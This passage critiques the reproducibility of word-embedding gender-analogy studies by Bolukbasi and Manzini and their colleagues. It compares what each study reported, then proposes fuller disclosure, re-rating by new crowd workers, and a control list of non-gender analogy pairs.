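| Information | Bolukbasi and colleagues, conference paper | Manzini and colleagues, third version |
|---|---|---|
| Generated analogies | 148 of 150 pairs, sorted by votes, without scores | Six examples |
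| Search settings | Formula, vocabulary and distance threshold | The 2016 task, with no formula named |
| Instructions to raters | Printed, with an error | No raters |
| Details of raters | Country only | No raters |
| Agreement between raters | Vote totals only | No raters |
| Second round of ratings | None | No raters |
| Control list | None | None |

To make the study repeatable, researchers would publish every word pair with its score, in the order the program produced them, so that readers could see which ones the researchers left out. They would also state the formula, vocabulary, distance threshold and rule on input words. They would give results for several gender pairs and several training runs, because a word pair that appeared in nine lists out of ten would deserve more trust than one that appeared in two.

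To let another team repeat the ratings, the researchers would publish the exact form, how they recruited and paid the workers, and the workers' ages, genders and backgrounds. They would also publish each worker's votes under an anonymous number, the level of agreement between workers, and a cutoff chosen in advance. Giving even thirty of the pairs to a new group would show whether the votes repeat. Reversing some pairs, such as "she is to carpentry as he is to sewing", would show whether workers read the analogy or only react to its words.

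The most useful addition would be a control list. Zhang and colleagues came close when they applied the step from "man" to "woman" to word pairs unrelated to gender, but they did not ask a crowd to rate the results. A better control would replace "she" and "he" with two similar words unrelated to gender and generate 150 pairs from the difference between them. The singular and plural of a noun would be a poor choice, because workers would dismiss "apples" and "apple" at a glance. The researchers would mix the control pairs with the real ones and present all of them as "she is to X as he is to Y". If workers called 2% of the control pairs stereotypes, almost all of the original 19% would be due to the gender direction. If they called 15% stereotypes, most of the 19% would come from people's readiness to find a stereotype when asked to look for one.
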